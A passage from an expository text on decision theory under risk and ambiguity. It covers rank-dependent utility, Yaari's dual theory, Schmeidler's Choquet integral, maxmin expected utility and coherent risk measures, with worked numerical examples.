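Subtracting leaves w(p + q) = w(p) + w(q), which is Cauchy's equation. A sure outcome has weight w(1) = 1. Splitting certainty into n equal parts gives n × w(1/n) = 1, so w(1/n) = 1/n. Adding m of these parts gives w(m/n) = m/n, so w(p) = p for every fraction p. Weights are never negative, so w(p + q) is at least w(p), and w never decreases. An irrational p lies between fractions as close to it as we like, and w(p) must lie between the same fractions, so w(p) = p.

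The proof needs gambles with three outcomes. For gambles with two, the weights only have to satisfy w(p) + w(1 − p) = 1, and the nonlinear function w(p) = 3p² − 2p³ satisfies this. But it gives three equally likely outcomes a weight of 7/27 each, and these sum to 7/9 instead of 1.

With a nonlinear w, the weights therefore cannot always sum to one, as in the psychologists' models of the 1940s and 1950s. Then w(p + q) differs from w(p) + w(q) for some p and q, so the value jumps when a tiny change splits one outcome into two, and the method violates stochastic dominance, as in the earlier examples.

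### Adding rank

In a passage that Diecidue and Wakker quote, Quiggin objected that when each probability is weighted separately, "any two outcomes with the same probability must have the same decision weight". He argued that people may distort the chance of an extreme outcome without doing the same to an equally likely middling one. He therefore let each weight depend on the whole list of probabilities, ordered by outcome. Diecidue and Wakker assume, more narrowly, that a weight depends only on the outcome's probability and its ranking position, which is the probability of getting that outcome or anything worse.

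A pessimist faces a gamble that pays 30, 20 or 10, each with probability ⅓. The pessimist gives the worst outcome, 10, a weight of ½, and gives 20 and 30 weights of ⅓ and 1/6. If the 20 changes to 0, 10 becomes the middle outcome and its weight falls to ⅓, although its probability is still ⅓.

The assumption determines the whole formula. Let φ(p) be the weight of the best outcome when that outcome has probability p. The chance of getting the best outcome or anything worse is always 1, so this weight depends only on p. We can find the weight of 20 by replacing 30 and 20 with a single outcome of 25 that has probability ⅔. The outcome 10 keeps the same probability and ranking position, so its weight doesn't change. Since the weights sum to one, 25 must have the combined weight of 30 and 20. The best outcome of the new gamble is 25, so its weight is φ(⅔). The weight of 30 is φ(⅓), so the weight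 of 20 is φ(⅔) − φ(⅓). For the pessimist, φ(⅓) = 1/6 and φ(⅔) = ½.

The same merging works for any number of outcomes and gives xₖ the weight φ(P(X ≥ xₖ)) − φ(P(X ≥ xₖ₊₁)). This is the weight qₖ that came from regrouping the layers. Stochastic dominance makes φ increasing, so φ is a distortion function.

Rank-dependent utility is the expected utility of X under Q_X:

V(X) = Σₖ qₖU(xₖ).

Utility increases with money, so U(X) ranks the states in the same order as X, and V(X) = D[U(X)]. *Deriving Rank-Dependent Expected Utility Through Probabilistic Consistency* (Zank, 2004) also gives the layer form, which starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each further step in utility, multiplied by the distorted probability of reaching it. When φ(p) = p, rank-dependent utility is ordinary expected utility. When U(x) = x, it is Yaari's dual theory, and V(X) = D[X].

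Because it has two functions, rank-dependent utility can describe people whom expected utility cannot. In expected utility, someone for whom each extra unit of money matters less than the last must dislike risk. *Risk Perception, Risk Attitude, and Decision* points out that under rank dependence such a person may still seek it. For example, let U(x) = √x and let φ be the optimistic function 2p − p². A gamble on 100 or nothing at even odds has a value of ¾ × 10 = 7.5, which is the utility of a sure 56.25, so this person prefers the gamble to a sure 50, the gamble's mean.

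Diecidue and Wakker note that other assumptions about the weights lead to other theories. For example, weights that depend on how good the gamble is as a whole give the betweenness theories.

### Attention, importance and belief

People may give a bad outcome more weight than its probability because they mistakenly expect bad things to happen to them more often than they do. Diecidue and Wakker allow that pessimism can have this origin, but they also describe a person who deliberately decides that bad outcomes deserve more consideration than equally likely good ones. The psychologist Lola Lopes, whose 1984 work they discuss, held that people who know the objective probabilities "may wish to weight outcomes differently at different points in the distribution". Elke Weber, another psychologist, compared such weighting to estimation when errors in one direction are worse than errors in the other.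 For example, a treasurer may plan for low revenue because a shortfall is worse than a surplus, without believing that revenue will be low.

Lopes took her idea from measures of income inequality. An economist who judges a society by its income distribution can give the poor more weight than their share of the population, and the philosopher John Rawls gave all the weight to the worst-off. These weights are not beliefs about how many poor people there are.

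The gamble on 30, 20 and 10 also counts against the belief reading. Changing 20 to 0 lowers the weight of the state that pays 10 from ½ to ⅓, but that state is just as likely as before, so there is no reason to change one's belief about whether it will occur. When the probabilities are unknown, the question is harder because a weight may combine a belief with an attitude. Diecidue and Wakker conjecture that it may be possible to separate the two.

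### The Allais choices

Allais asked people to make two choices. The first was between 1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of 5 million, an 89% chance of 1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second was between an 11% chance of 1 million and a 10% chance of 5 million. Most people take the sure million in the first and the 10% chance of 5 million in the second.

The four gambles are easiest to compare when we divide the possibilities into events with probabilities 10%, 1% and 89%. In the last two columns of the table, the utilities of 0, 1 million and 5 million are 0, 1 and 2, and φ(p) = p².

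| Gamble | 10% slice | 1% slice | 89% slice | Expected utility | Rank-dependent utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure million | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million | 1 | 1 |
| Mixed gamble | 5 million | 0 | 1 million | 1.09 | 0.9901 |
| 11% chance of 1 million | 1 million | 1 million | 0 | 0.11 | 0.0121 |
| 10% chance of 5 million | 5 million | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

Within each pair, the two gambles pay the same in the 89% slice. Under expected utility, that slice adds the same amount to both, so it cannot affect the choice. The rest is identical in the two pairs, so an expected utility maximizer who takes the sure million must also take the 11% chance of 1 million, whatever the utilities are. Rank-dependent utility gives the popular answers to both questions, since the sure million is worth 1 against 0.9901 for its alternative, and the 11% chance of 1 million is worth 0.0121 against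 0.02 for its alternative.

In both choices, people can give up 1 million in the 1% slice to get 5 million instead of 1 million in the 10% slice. The larger prize adds φ(0.10) × (2 − 1) = 0.01 each time. The loss in the 1% slice depends on where that slice ranks. In the first choice, it lowers the chance of getting at least 1 million from 100% to 99%, a loss of φ(1) − φ(0.99) = 0.0199. In the second, it lowers that chance from 11% to 10%, a loss of φ(0.11) − φ(0.10) = 0.0021. The 1% slice has about nine times as much weight in the first choice, where giving it up means giving up certainty.

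With φ(p) = p², the popular answers follow not just for the utilities 0, 1 and 2 but whenever 5 million has between 1.21 and 2.99 times the utility of 1 million. Abdellaoui (2002), in *A Genuine Rank-Dependent Generalization of the von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theorem*, uses the larger prize as a yardstick for comparing steps in probability. For people who give the popular answers, the step from 99% to 100% outweighs the yardstick and the step from 10% to 11% does not, so φ(1) − φ(0.99) must exceed φ(0.11) − φ(0.10) whatever their utilities. He requires that no other yardstick reverse the order of two such steps. He proves that preferences follow rank-dependent utility with a strictly increasing, continuous φ if and only if they meet this requirement, respect stochastic dominance, are continuous and rank all gambles. His proof does not need outcomes to be amounts of money, so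 it also covers gambles on health or cars.

Expected utility theorists derive their formula from the independence axiom, under which the part that two gambles share never affects the choice between them. Zank identifies how much of this axiom still holds under rank-dependent utility. Replacing the shared part does not affect the choice as long as the shared outcomes, before and after, are all at least as good as every other outcome in both gambles, or all at least as bad. Allais's change does not meet this condition because the shared 89% first pays 1 million, which lies between the other outcomes of 0 and 5 million, and then pays nothing, the lowest outcome.

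### Yaari's axioms

Yaari objected that expected utility uses the curve of U to describe two different things, how the value of money changes with wealth and how much a person dislikes uncertainty. A poor farmer suffers more than a rich one from losing a sheep because he has less wealth, whatever either of them feels about uncertainty. In Yaari's own theory, each extra unit of money has the same value, and φ alone expresses the attitude to risk.

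EconPort's *The Dual Theory*, part of an online teaching handbook, sets out Yaari's five axioms for gambles that pay between 0 and 1. Expected utility maximizers satisfy four of them. Under these four, two gambles with the same distribution are equally good. A person can rank any two gambles, and the rankings are transitive. Small enough changes in the gambles do not reverse a strict preference, and a gamble that stochastically dominates another is at least as good.

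The fifth axiom, dual independence, replaces ordinary independence. Under ordinary independence, someone who prefers X to Y also prefers a lottery that gives X or Z to one that gives Y or Z with the same chances. Dual independence mixes payments instead of probabilities, so someone who prefers X to Y also prefers a portfolio of half X and half Z to one of half Y and half Z, and likewise for any other shares. Yaari required this only when X, Y and Z are comonotonic, and he wrote that the axiom's economic interpretation "lies in the intuitive meaning of comonotonicity".

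The two kinds of mixture give different gambles. For example, we can mix the earlier gamble, which pays 30 on heads and 10 on tails, with a sure 20. A lottery that gives one or the other with equal probability pays 30, 20 or 10 with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼. Holding half of each pays 25 on heads and 15 on tails. The table compares an expected utility maximizer with U(x) = √x and a dual agent (someone who follows Yaari's theory) with φ(p) = p².

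| | Average of the two separate values | Lottery over the two | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 4.396 | 4.396 | 4.436 |
| Dual theory | 17.5 | 16.25 | 17.5 |

Expected utility is linear in probabilities, so it gives the average for the lottery. The dual theory is instead linear in comonotonic payments, so it gives the average for the portfolio.

The restriction to comonotonic gambles is necessary. A dual agent with φ(p) = p² values a coin gamble that pays 30 on heads and 10 on tails at 15, and so prefers a sure 16. Averaging the payoffs of each option with those of the opposite gamble, which pays 10 on heads and 30 on tails, turns the coin gamble into a sure 20 and the sure 16 into a gamble on 13 and 23, which the agent values at 13 + 10 × ¼ = 15.5. The preference reverses because the opposite gamble hedges the coin gamble but not the sure amount.

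Yaari's theorem states that preferences satisfy the five axioms if and only if there is a continuous, nondecreasing φ such that people prefer the gamble with the higher distorted expectation. The main step of the proof starts by defining φ(p) as the sure amount that is as good as a chance p of getting 1. Any gamble with finitely many outcomes is a stack of layers. These layers are comonotonic with one another and with sure amounts, so dual independence lets us replace each layer in turn with its sure equivalent. For example, the gamble that pays 0, 50 or 100 with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 is an equal mixture of two bets on 100, one that pays with probability 0.5 and one that pays with probability 0.2. If φ(p) = p², these bets are as good as a sure 25 and a sure 4. Replacing them one at a time turns the mixture into a sure 14.5, which is the gamble's distorted expectation.

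### Aversion to spreads

Economists use two definitions of risk aversion. People are weakly risk averse if they never prefer a gamble to its mean. They are strongly risk averse if they dislike every mean-preserving spread, a change that moves payouts further apart without changing their mean. Under expected utility, the two definitions are equivalent, and both hold exactly when U is concave. In the dual theory, a person can be weakly risk averse without being strongly risk averse.

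Suppose two states each have probability δ, and a small amount ε of payout moves from the worse state to the better one without changing the order of any states. This spread leaves the weights unchanged, so the value changes by ε times the difference between the better state's weight and the worse state's. A state's weight is φ(p + δ) − φ(p), where p is the probability of doing better than that state. If φ is convex, this weight does not fall as p rises, so the worse state has at least as much weight as the better one and the spread cannot raise the value. Larger spreads are sequences of such small ones, so they cannot raise it either. If φ is not convex, there are two slices of equal probability in which the better-ranked one has more weight, and a spread between them raises the value. A dual agent is therefore strongly risk averse exactly when φ is convex.

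Weak risk aversion requires only that φ(p) never exceed p. For example, let φ connect the points φ(0) = 0, φ(⅓) = ¼, φ(⅔) = ⅓ and φ(1) = 1 with straight lines. It lies below the diagonal but is not convex, and it gives the best, middle and worst of three equally likely outcomes weights of 1/4, 1/12 and 2/3. A gamble that pays 20, 20 and 5 has a value of 10, below its mean of 15. Spreading the two upper payouts to 25 and 15 leaves the mean unchanged but raises the value to about 10.8. A person with these weights is therefore weakly risk averse but prefers some gambles to less risky ones with the same mean. *Diversification Preferences and Risk Attitudes* (2026) relates the two definitions to people's attitudes to diversifying between various kinds of gambles.

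In the dual theory, a convex φ also means that a portfolio of gambles is never worth less than their average value, and drawing lots between them is never worth more, as with the 17.5 and 16.25 in the table above. Wakker and Yang (2021), in *Concave/convex weighting and utility functions for risk*, prove that these two properties are equivalent in Yaari's theory, without assuming that φ is continuous. Under other theories, the properties are distinct.

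### The price of linearity

Linearity in money has the odd consequence that an investor never does better by splitting money between cash and a share than by holding only one of them. Suppose someone has 100 to divide between cash, which earns nothing, and a share that gains g or loses 40% at even odds. If R is the share's return and s is the fraction invested, the investor ends up with 100 + 100sR. This is an increasing function of R for every positive s, so all these portfolios have the same measure Q_R, and their value is 100 plus 100s times the mean of R under Q_R. Because this value is linear in s, the investor puts in everything if the mean is positive and nothing if it is negative.

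With φ(p) = p², the share's gain gets a weight of ¼ and its loss ¾, so the reweighted mean is positive only when g exceeds 120%. A dual investor buys none of the share at a gain of 119% and puts in all 100 at 121%. An expected utility maximizer with logarithmic utility starts to buy when g exceeds 40% and buys more as g rises, investing 25% of the money when g is 50% and 83% when it is 120%. Under rank-dependent utility with logarithmic U and φ(p) = p², the investor holds only cash until g exceeds 120% and then buys gradually, investing 25% of the money when g is 200%.

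The all-or-nothing result depends on having a safe asset and a single risky one. Hadar and Seo (1995), in *Asset diversification in Yaari's dual theory*, show that with two or more risky assets, conditions sufficient for expected utility maximizers to diversify are also sufficient for dual agents. The two opposite coin gambles illustrate this. When φ(p) = p², holding only one of them has a value of 15. The value rises to 20 as the share of the other increases to one half. Beyond that it falls, because the other side of the coin now pays more and the weights change accordingly.

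Linearity in payouts gives the dual theory its own version of Allais's problem. Dual agents cannot reverse a choice when all the payouts grow by the same factor or the same amount, just as expected utility maximizers cannot when all the probabilities of winning shrink by the same factor. Cox, Sadiraj and Schmidt, in *Paradoxes and Mechanisms for Choice under Risk*, tested this with pairs of gambles. One pair offers a sure $6 or an 80% chance of $10. Another adds $12 to every payout, offering a sure $18 or a gamble that pays $22 with probability 80% and $12 otherwise. A dual agent must choose the safe option in both pairs or the risky option in both, even though the risky option in the second pair always pays something. Yaari accepted that people who switched would refute his theory, just as the Allais choices refute expected utility.

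The difficulty is plainer at larger stakes. If φ(½) = 0.4, someone prefers an even chance of 3 to a sure 1, so by linearity they must also prefer an even chance of 3 million to a sure million, however poor they are. The theory does not explain every version of the Allais choices either. If 5 million is worth five times as much as 1 million and φ(p) = p², the mixed gamble is worth 1.02 million, so the theory predicts that people will choose it over the sure million. With the more pessimistic p³, the gamble is worth about 0.97 million, and the theory again predicts the popular choices. EconPort describes the dual theory's anomalies as the exact reverse of those of expected utility. Rank-dependent utility avoids both kinds because neither U nor φ has to be linear, but with two free functions it also rules out fewer patterns of choice.

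### Schmeidler's theorem

Yaari's axioms assume known probabilities. Schmeidler proved a more general result in *Integral representation without additivity* (1986), which begins with a rule, I, that gives a number to every bounded gamble. Suppose that I is monotone, meaning that a gamble that pays at least as much in every state never gets a lower number. Suppose also that I[X + Y] = I[X] + I[Y] whenever X and Y are comonotonic, and that a sure 1 gets the number 1. Then I is a Choquet integral, which is the layer formula with a capacity v in place of the distorted probability:

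I[X] = ∫₀^∞ v(X ≥ x) dx for nonnegative X.

Conversely, every Choquet integral has these properties. To prove the formula, let v(A) be the value under I of a bet that pays 1 if the event A happens. Any X is comonotonic with itself, so I[2X] = 2I[X], and similar steps show that I[aX] = aI[X] for every positive rational number a. For nonnegative X, monotonicity extends this to all positive numbers. A gamble X with finitely many outcomes is a sum of layers, each paying a fixed amount if X reaches a certain level. The layers are comonotonic, so their values add, which gives the formula. Any other bounded gamble lies between two such gambles whose values are as close as we like, so by monotonicity the formula holds for it too.

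Not every Choquet integral is a distorted expectation. Suppose someone values a bet that pays 100 on heads at 50 if the coin is fair and at 40 if its bias is unknown, and values bets on tails the same way. By symmetry, this person may regard the two sides of the unknown coin as equally likely. But no single φ can describe these values, since φ(½) would have to be both 0.5 and 0.4. Schmeidler's 1989 theory of decisions without known probabilities covers cases like this.

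A Choquet integral is a distorted expectation when the value of a gamble depends only on its distribution under P. If two events have the same probability, bets on them have the same distribution and therefore the same value, so v(A) = φ(P(A)) for some function φ. Monotonicity makes φ nondecreasing if there are events of every probability. Wakker (1990), in *Under stochastic dominance Choquet-expected utility and anticipated utility are identical*, reaches the same conclusion from stochastic dominance and infers that Schmeidler's generalization of expected utility is the same as Quiggin and Yaari's. Wang and Ziegel show that, for bounded gambles on a space where no state has positive probability, a rule is a distorted expectation exactly when it depends only on the distribution, is monotone, is additive for comonotonic gambles and rises by b when a sure amount b is added to the gamble. They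 also show that Yaari's independence for comonotonic gambles, together with the requirement that a sure amount c have value c, can replace the last two conditions.

### Is rank dependence only a technical device?

Diecidue and Wakker argue that rank dependence describes pessimism, optimism and hedging, which people recognized long before anyone wrote down the formula. They are answering the suspicion that comonotonicity serves only to make the mathematics neat, and they cite R. Duncan Luce, Zvi Safra and Uzi Segal, who all thought that the theory still lacked a full intuitive foundation. Leonard Savage, whose 1954 book is a foundation of expected utility theory, had himself remarked that expected utility has no place for optimism or pessimism. In rank-dependent utility, pessimism means that an outcome gets more weight as its rank worsens, which is the same as a convex φ.

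The axioms cover only comonotonic gambles because other gambles can hedge each other, like the two opposite bets on the coin. Wakker (1990), in *Characterizing Optimism and Pessimism Directly through Comonotonicity*, turns this into an axiom for pessimists. Suppose someone prefers X to Y, and each is mixed with Z. If Y and Z are comonotonic, Z cannot hedge Y. It may hedge X, but a pessimist would welcome that, so the preference for X should remain. Wakker proves that replacing Yaari's independence axiom with this one adds only the convexity of φ to Yaari's theorem. The axiom for optimists instead assumes that X and Z are comonotonic, and φ is then concave. He also proves the converse of the earlier result, that if P has no atoms, the capacity φ(P(A)) is supermodular only if φ is convex. To see why, let A ⊂ B ⊂ C be events with P(B) halfway between P(A) and P(C). The union of A and the part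 of C outside B has the same probability as B. This event and B together cover C and overlap in A, so supermodularity implies that φ(P(A)) + φ(P(C)) is at least 2φ(P(B)).

Restricting independence to comonotonic gambles allows rank dependence, and results on the opposite restriction give some support for drawing the line there. *Anticomonotonicity for Preference Axioms* (2023) studies gambles that vary in opposite directions, which offer the most hedging. It uses them to build some new models, but it also finds that several traditional axioms yield no new model when they apply only to such gambles.

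Comonotonicity also helps experimenters measure U. Diecidue and Wakker point out that if an experiment uses only comonotonic gambles, the effects of pessimism and optimism stay constant and so do not bias the measurement.

The reply answers only part of the objection. *Dual Betweenness* argues that rank should follow from a theory's axioms, whereas the usual axioms mention the ranking of outcomes from the start. It gives axioms that do not mention order and lead to a generalization of Yaari's theory.

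A pessimist would presumably worry more about a very bad outcome than about one slightly below the rest, but in rank-dependent utility the weights depend on the order of the outcomes and not on the gaps between them. Diecidue and Wakker concede that the size of the gaps probably matters too, and they defend rank dependence as a "pragmatic compromise between generality and parsimony". The simplification makes little difference when the gaps are small. Their pessimist would give payouts of 30, 29.99 and 29.98 the same weights as 30, 20 and 10, including ½ on the lowest, but with U(x) = x the value of the first set is only a third of a cent below its mean. Larger gaps matter more, because the weight on the worst outcome is ½ whether that outcome is a small loss or ruin, and only U can distinguish them.

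## The weights as a worst case within a set of probability measures

Quiggin, Yaari and others who interpret the weights as an attitude assume that people accept P and then weight outcomes by rank. The weights can also come from a person who considers many probability measures, computes a gamble's mean under each and values the gamble at the lowest mean. When φ is convex, the lowest mean over one fixed set of measures equals the distorted expectation for every gamble X, and Q_X is the measure in that set that gives X its lowest mean.

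### The core

For a convex φ, the core is the set of all probability measures Q such that

Q(A) ≥ φ(P(A)) for every event A.

This gives each event a lower bound on its probability, and therefore also an upper bound. If A has probability p under P, its complement has probability at least φ(1 − p) under Q, so A has probability at most 1 − φ(1 − p), which is the dual function ψ(p). With φ(p) = p², an event with probability 0.5 under P can have any probability from 0.25 to 0.75 in the core, and an event with probability 0.1 can have any from 0.01 to 0.19. P always belongs to the core, because φ is convex and so φ(p) ≤ p.

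The theorem is that D[X] is the lowest mean of X under any measure in the core. To prove it, we need to show that no measure in the core gives X a lower mean than D[X], and that some measure in the core gives it a mean of exactly D[X].

The layer formula shows that a nonnegative X has a mean of at least D[X] under any measure Q in the core. The mean of X under Q is the integral of Q(X ≥ x) over x ≥ 0. The core condition applies to the event X ≥ x, so Q(X ≥ x) ≥ φ(P(X ≥ x)) for every x. Integrating both sides gives the lower bound.

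The mean of X under Q_X is D[X], so it remains to show that Q_X is in the core. Suppose first that X varies continuously. Take any event A, let a be its probability under P, and let B be the event that X is at least x, with x chosen so that B also has probability a under P. The part of A outside B and the part of B outside A are then equally likely under P, and X is lower everywhere in the first part than in the second. Because φ is convex, the factor by which Q_X multiplies a state's probability never rises as X increases. Q_X therefore gives the first part at least as much probability as the second, so Q_X(A) ≥ Q_X(B). Since B has the form "X is at least x", Q_X(B) = φ(a), which is the minimum probability the core allows for A.

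If X has ties, the cutoff may fall within a group of tied states. The weight on the best outcomes with total probability a is then the height at a of a line segment joining two points on the graph of φ. Because φ is convex, this segment is never below the graph, so the weight is still at least φ(a).

The gamble that pays 0, 50 or 100 with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 illustrates the result with φ(p) = p².

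| X pays | Probability under P | Floor | Probability under Q_X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 50 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 50 or 100 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 or 100 | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| 0 or 50 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.96 |

Q_X assigns exactly the floor probability to "100" and to "50 or 100", the events of reaching the two layers. Any measure in the core that gives X a mean of 14.5 must do the same, and Q_X is the only measure that does. The two other measures that gave X a mean of 14.5 in an earlier example are outside the core, because one puts no weight on 50, whose floor is 0.09, and the other puts none on 100, whose floor is 0.04.

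In *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) credit Schmeidler with the general theorem, which holds for any supermodular capacity. *On conditional distortion risk measures under uncertainty* (2022) extends the version for distortions to distortion functions that depend on a random background factor. When that factor is constant, the result reduces to the classical one.

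### The measures behind each ranking

A probability measure on a coin toss is determined by the probability h of heads. If the coin is fair and φ(p) = p², a measure is in the core when h and 1 − h are both at least φ(½) = ¼, so the core contains every h from ¼ to ¾. The gamble that pays 30 on heads and 10 on tails has a mean of 10 + 20h, which is lowest at h = ¼, where it equals 15. The opposite gamble, which pays 10 on heads and 30 on tails, has a mean of 30 − 20h, which is lowest at h = ¾, where it also equals 15. These two measures, which seemed to contradict each other earlier, are the endpoints of the same set.

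If n states are equally likely and the weights are all different, each of the n! rankings of the states has its own measure. The core consists of these n! measures and all their weighted averages. Suppose some Q in the core were not such an average. A flat surface would then separate Q from all the averages, so some gamble would have a lower mean under Q than under any of the n! measures. But one of those measures gives the gamble its distorted expectation, and no measure in the core gives it a lower mean.

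For three equally likely states and φ(p) = p², the weights are 1/9, 3/9 and 5/9. The six ways of assigning them to the states are the corners of a hexagon, with P at its centre. Ten states have 3,628,800 rankings, but finding the worst measure for a given gamble only requires sorting the payouts and assigning the weights in order, with the largest weight on the lowest payout.

### Why a minimum favours diversification

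Let Q* be the measure in the core under which X + Y has its lowest mean. That mean is the sum of the means of X and Y under Q*, and neither of these can be lower than the gamble's own lowest mean. Therefore

D[X + Y] ≥ D[X] + D[Y].

The minimum expectation over any set of measures is superadditive. When we value two gambles separately, we can use a different worst measure for each, but when we value them together, the same measure has to apply to both.

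Suppose two bets each pay 100 if a fair coin lands heads, and the two coins are independent. With φ(p) = p², each bet has a value of 25. A combination of half of each bet pays 100, 50 or 0 with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼, so its value is 50 × (¾)² + 50 × (¼)² = 31.25. The core contains a measure that lowers the first coin's chance of heads to ¼ and another that lowers the second coin's chance to ¼, but no measure that lowers both to ¼. Under every measure in the core, the average of the two chances is at least 5/16.

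If X and Y are comonotonic, Q_{X+Y} is a worst measure for both X and Y, so D[X + Y] = D[X] + D[Y]. Therefore, if we know the distributions of two gambles X and Y but not how they are related, the lowest possible value of D[X + Y] is D[X] + D[Y].

### Optimists and inverse-S functions

For a concave φ, the same proof with the inequalities reversed shows that D[X] is the highest mean of X over the measures with Q(A) ≤ φ(P(A)) for every A. The lower bounds Q(A) ≥ P(A)² and the upper bounds Q(A) ≤ 2P(A) − P(A)² define the same set of measures, because p² and 2p − p² are duals of each other. A pessimist who uses p² and an optimist who uses 2p − p² therefore consider the same measures, but the pessimist values the gamble on 0, 50 and 100 at its lowest mean, 14.5, and the optimist at its highest, 55.5.

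A maximum is subadditive, so optimists gain nothing from hedging. *Counter-monotonic risk allocations and distortion risk measures* (Ghossoub, Ren and Wang, 2024) studies how people with the same φ should divide a risky total among themselves. Risk-seeking people do best when the division in effect has them gambling against each other.

With an inverse-S function, the distorted expectation is neither a minimum nor a maximum over a set of measures. Let φ(0.01) = 0.05 and φ(0.99) = 0.92 as before, and divide the possibilities into 100 events with probability 0.01 each. Any measure in the core would have to give each event at least 0.05, for a total of 5, so the core is empty. No other set of measures would work either, because a minimum of expectations is superadditive. A lottery ticket that pays 1,000 in one of these events has a value of 50, so 100 tickets, one for each event, have a total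 value of 5,000 when valued separately, but together they pay a sure 1,000. A maximum would have to be subadditive, and that fails too. A 99% chance of keeping 1,000 has a value of 920, and insurance that pays 1,000 in case of loss has a value of 50. Together they are worth 1,000, which is more than 970.

The worst-case reading therefore covers only convex functions. Ghossoub and colleagues list the equivalent conditions for losses. Restated for gains, these conditions imply that a distorted expectation is superadditive exactly when φ is convex. Dean and Ortoleva, in *Allais, Ellsberg, and Preferences for Hedging*, assume that people always like to hedge and accept that this excludes the S-shaped functions that experiments support. The reading does cover people who dislike every mean-preserving spread and whose preferences follow rank-dependent utility. Carlier and Dana note that such people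 have a concave U and a convex φ. They therefore value a gamble at its lowest expected utility over the core.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

The worst-case reading is most natural when no probability measure P is given. Economists speak of risk when people know the probabilities, and of uncertainty or ambiguity when, as Epstein (1999) puts it, their information is too imprecise to be summarized by a probability measure.

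Daniel Ellsberg proposed the standard example in 1961. Two urns each contain 100 balls, all either red or black. Urn A has 50 of each, but the mix in urn B is unknown. A person wins $100 by correctly guessing the colour of a ball drawn from one of the urns. People are typically indifferent between the colours in each urn but prefer a bet on A to a bet on B. No probability measure agrees with these choices, because indifference between the colours in B implies that each has probability 1/2, the same as in A.

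In Schmeidler's 1989 theory, a person can give red and black in urn B a capacity of 0.4 each. The core of this capacity contains every chance of black from 0.4 to 0.6. If utility is linear in money, each bet on B has a value of 40, and a bet on A has a value of 50. Schmeidler calls people uncertainty averse if, whenever they are indifferent between two options, they like a lottery over them at least as much. For example, if a fair coin decides which colour to bet on, the chance of winning is one half whatever urn B contains, so the value rises from 40 to 50. People are uncertainty averse in this sense exactly when their capacity is supermodular, so they are also the people who value each option at its lowest expected utility over the core.

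Gilboa and Schmeidler start from the set of measures. They suggest that a person facing urn B has too little information to settle on one probability measure, so considers several and looks at the lowest expected utility. Besides uncertainty aversion and the usual conditions, they require that a preference between two options stay the same when both are mixed in the same proportion with an option that is the same in every state. They prove that these conditions hold if and only if there are a utility function and a closed, convex set C of measures such that the person ranks options by their lowest expected utility over C. C is unique unless the person is indifferent between all options. This theory is known as maxmin expected utility, and it uses the decision rule that the statistician Abraham Wald proposed for problems with no known prior distribution.

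The theory coincides with Schmeidler's when C is the core of a supermodular capacity, but C can also be smaller than the core and still give every event the same lowest probability. Take three equally likely states and let C be the triangle, inside the earlier hexagon, that contains the measures (1/9, 3/9, 5/9), (3/9, 5/9, 1/9) and (5/9, 1/9, 3/9) and all their weighted averages. Over both sets, the lowest probability is 1/9 for each state and 4/9 for each pair of states. A gamble that pays 20, 10 and 0 in the three states has a lowest mean of 50/9 over both sets. If it pays 20, 0 and 10 instead, its lowest mean is still 50/9 over the hexagon but 70/9 over the triangle. The two gambles have the same distribution under P, so every distorted expectation gives them the same value. Worst cases over sets of measures are therefore a much larger family than pessimistic distorted expectations.

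### Coherent risk measures

Researchers in mathematical finance reached a similar formula while looking for good ways to measure risk. *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) sets out four desirable properties, which are easiest to state if the value of a position is defined as minus its risk. A position that pays at least as much in every state has at least as high a value, adding a sure amount b to a position adds b to its value, doubling a position doubles its value, and the value of two positions combined is at least the sum of their separate values. Risk measures with all four properties are called coherent. *Simulation of Coherent Risk Measures Based on Generalized Scenarios* explains that every coherent risk measure is the highest expected loss over a set of probability measures.

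Every distorted expectation has the first three properties. Value at risk, which is a quantile, lacks the fourth. Suppose a loan repays 100 with probability 0.97 and otherwise nothing. If a bank ignores the worst 5% of cases, it values the loan at 100. Two independent loans both repay with probability of only about 0.94, so the bank also values the pair at 100, compared with 200 for the two valued separately, and it appears to lose by diversifying. Expected shortfall, which averages the worst 5% of cases, values one loan at 40 and the pair at about 98, which is more than the 80 for the two valued separately.

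The core of expected shortfall over the worst fraction α of cases contains every probability measure that multiplies no event's probability by more than 1/α. When α = 0.05, the limit is a factor of 20, and the worst measure for a portfolio applies that factor to the portfolio's worst 5% of cases.

The triangle of measures above also defines a coherent risk measure, but that risk measure does not depend only on the distribution. Kusuoka's theorem describes the coherent risk measures that depend only on the distribution, some of which require a minimum over several distortions.

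### Distorting and minimizing together

In *A Rank-Dependent Theory for Decision under Risk and Ambiguity*, Laeven and Stadje (2023) use a distortion for known probabilities and a minimum for unknown ones. They separate the state of the world, such as the contents of an urn, from the chance events that follow, such as the draw of a ball. For each state, the person computes a rank-dependent utility. The person then averages these values under each measure Q on the states, adds a penalty c(Q) that is larger for less plausible measures, and takes the lowest total.

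Suppose urn B contains either 40 or 60 black balls, φ(p) = p² and U(x) = x. A bet of 100 on black has a value of 16 if there are 40 black balls and 36 if there are 60. If all measures on the two cases are equally plausible, the penalty is zero, so the bet takes the lower value, 16. The same bet on an urn with 50 black balls has a mean of 50 and a value of 25. The fall from 50 to 25 reflects the person's attitude to risk, and the fall from 25 to 16 reflects ambiguity.

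Macroeconomists often set the penalty to θ times the relative entropy of Q, which describes how far Q is from a reference measure. If the reference measure makes the two cases equally likely and θ = 10, the bet has a value of about 21.7. As θ grows, the value approaches 26, the plain average of 16 and 36, which is more than the 25 for the known urn. This person therefore prefers urn A, as Ellsberg's subjects do, only if θ is small enough. Similarly, Dean and Ortoleva find that in their model a liking for hedging does not guarantee Ellsberg's pattern if people distort known probabilities strongly enough.

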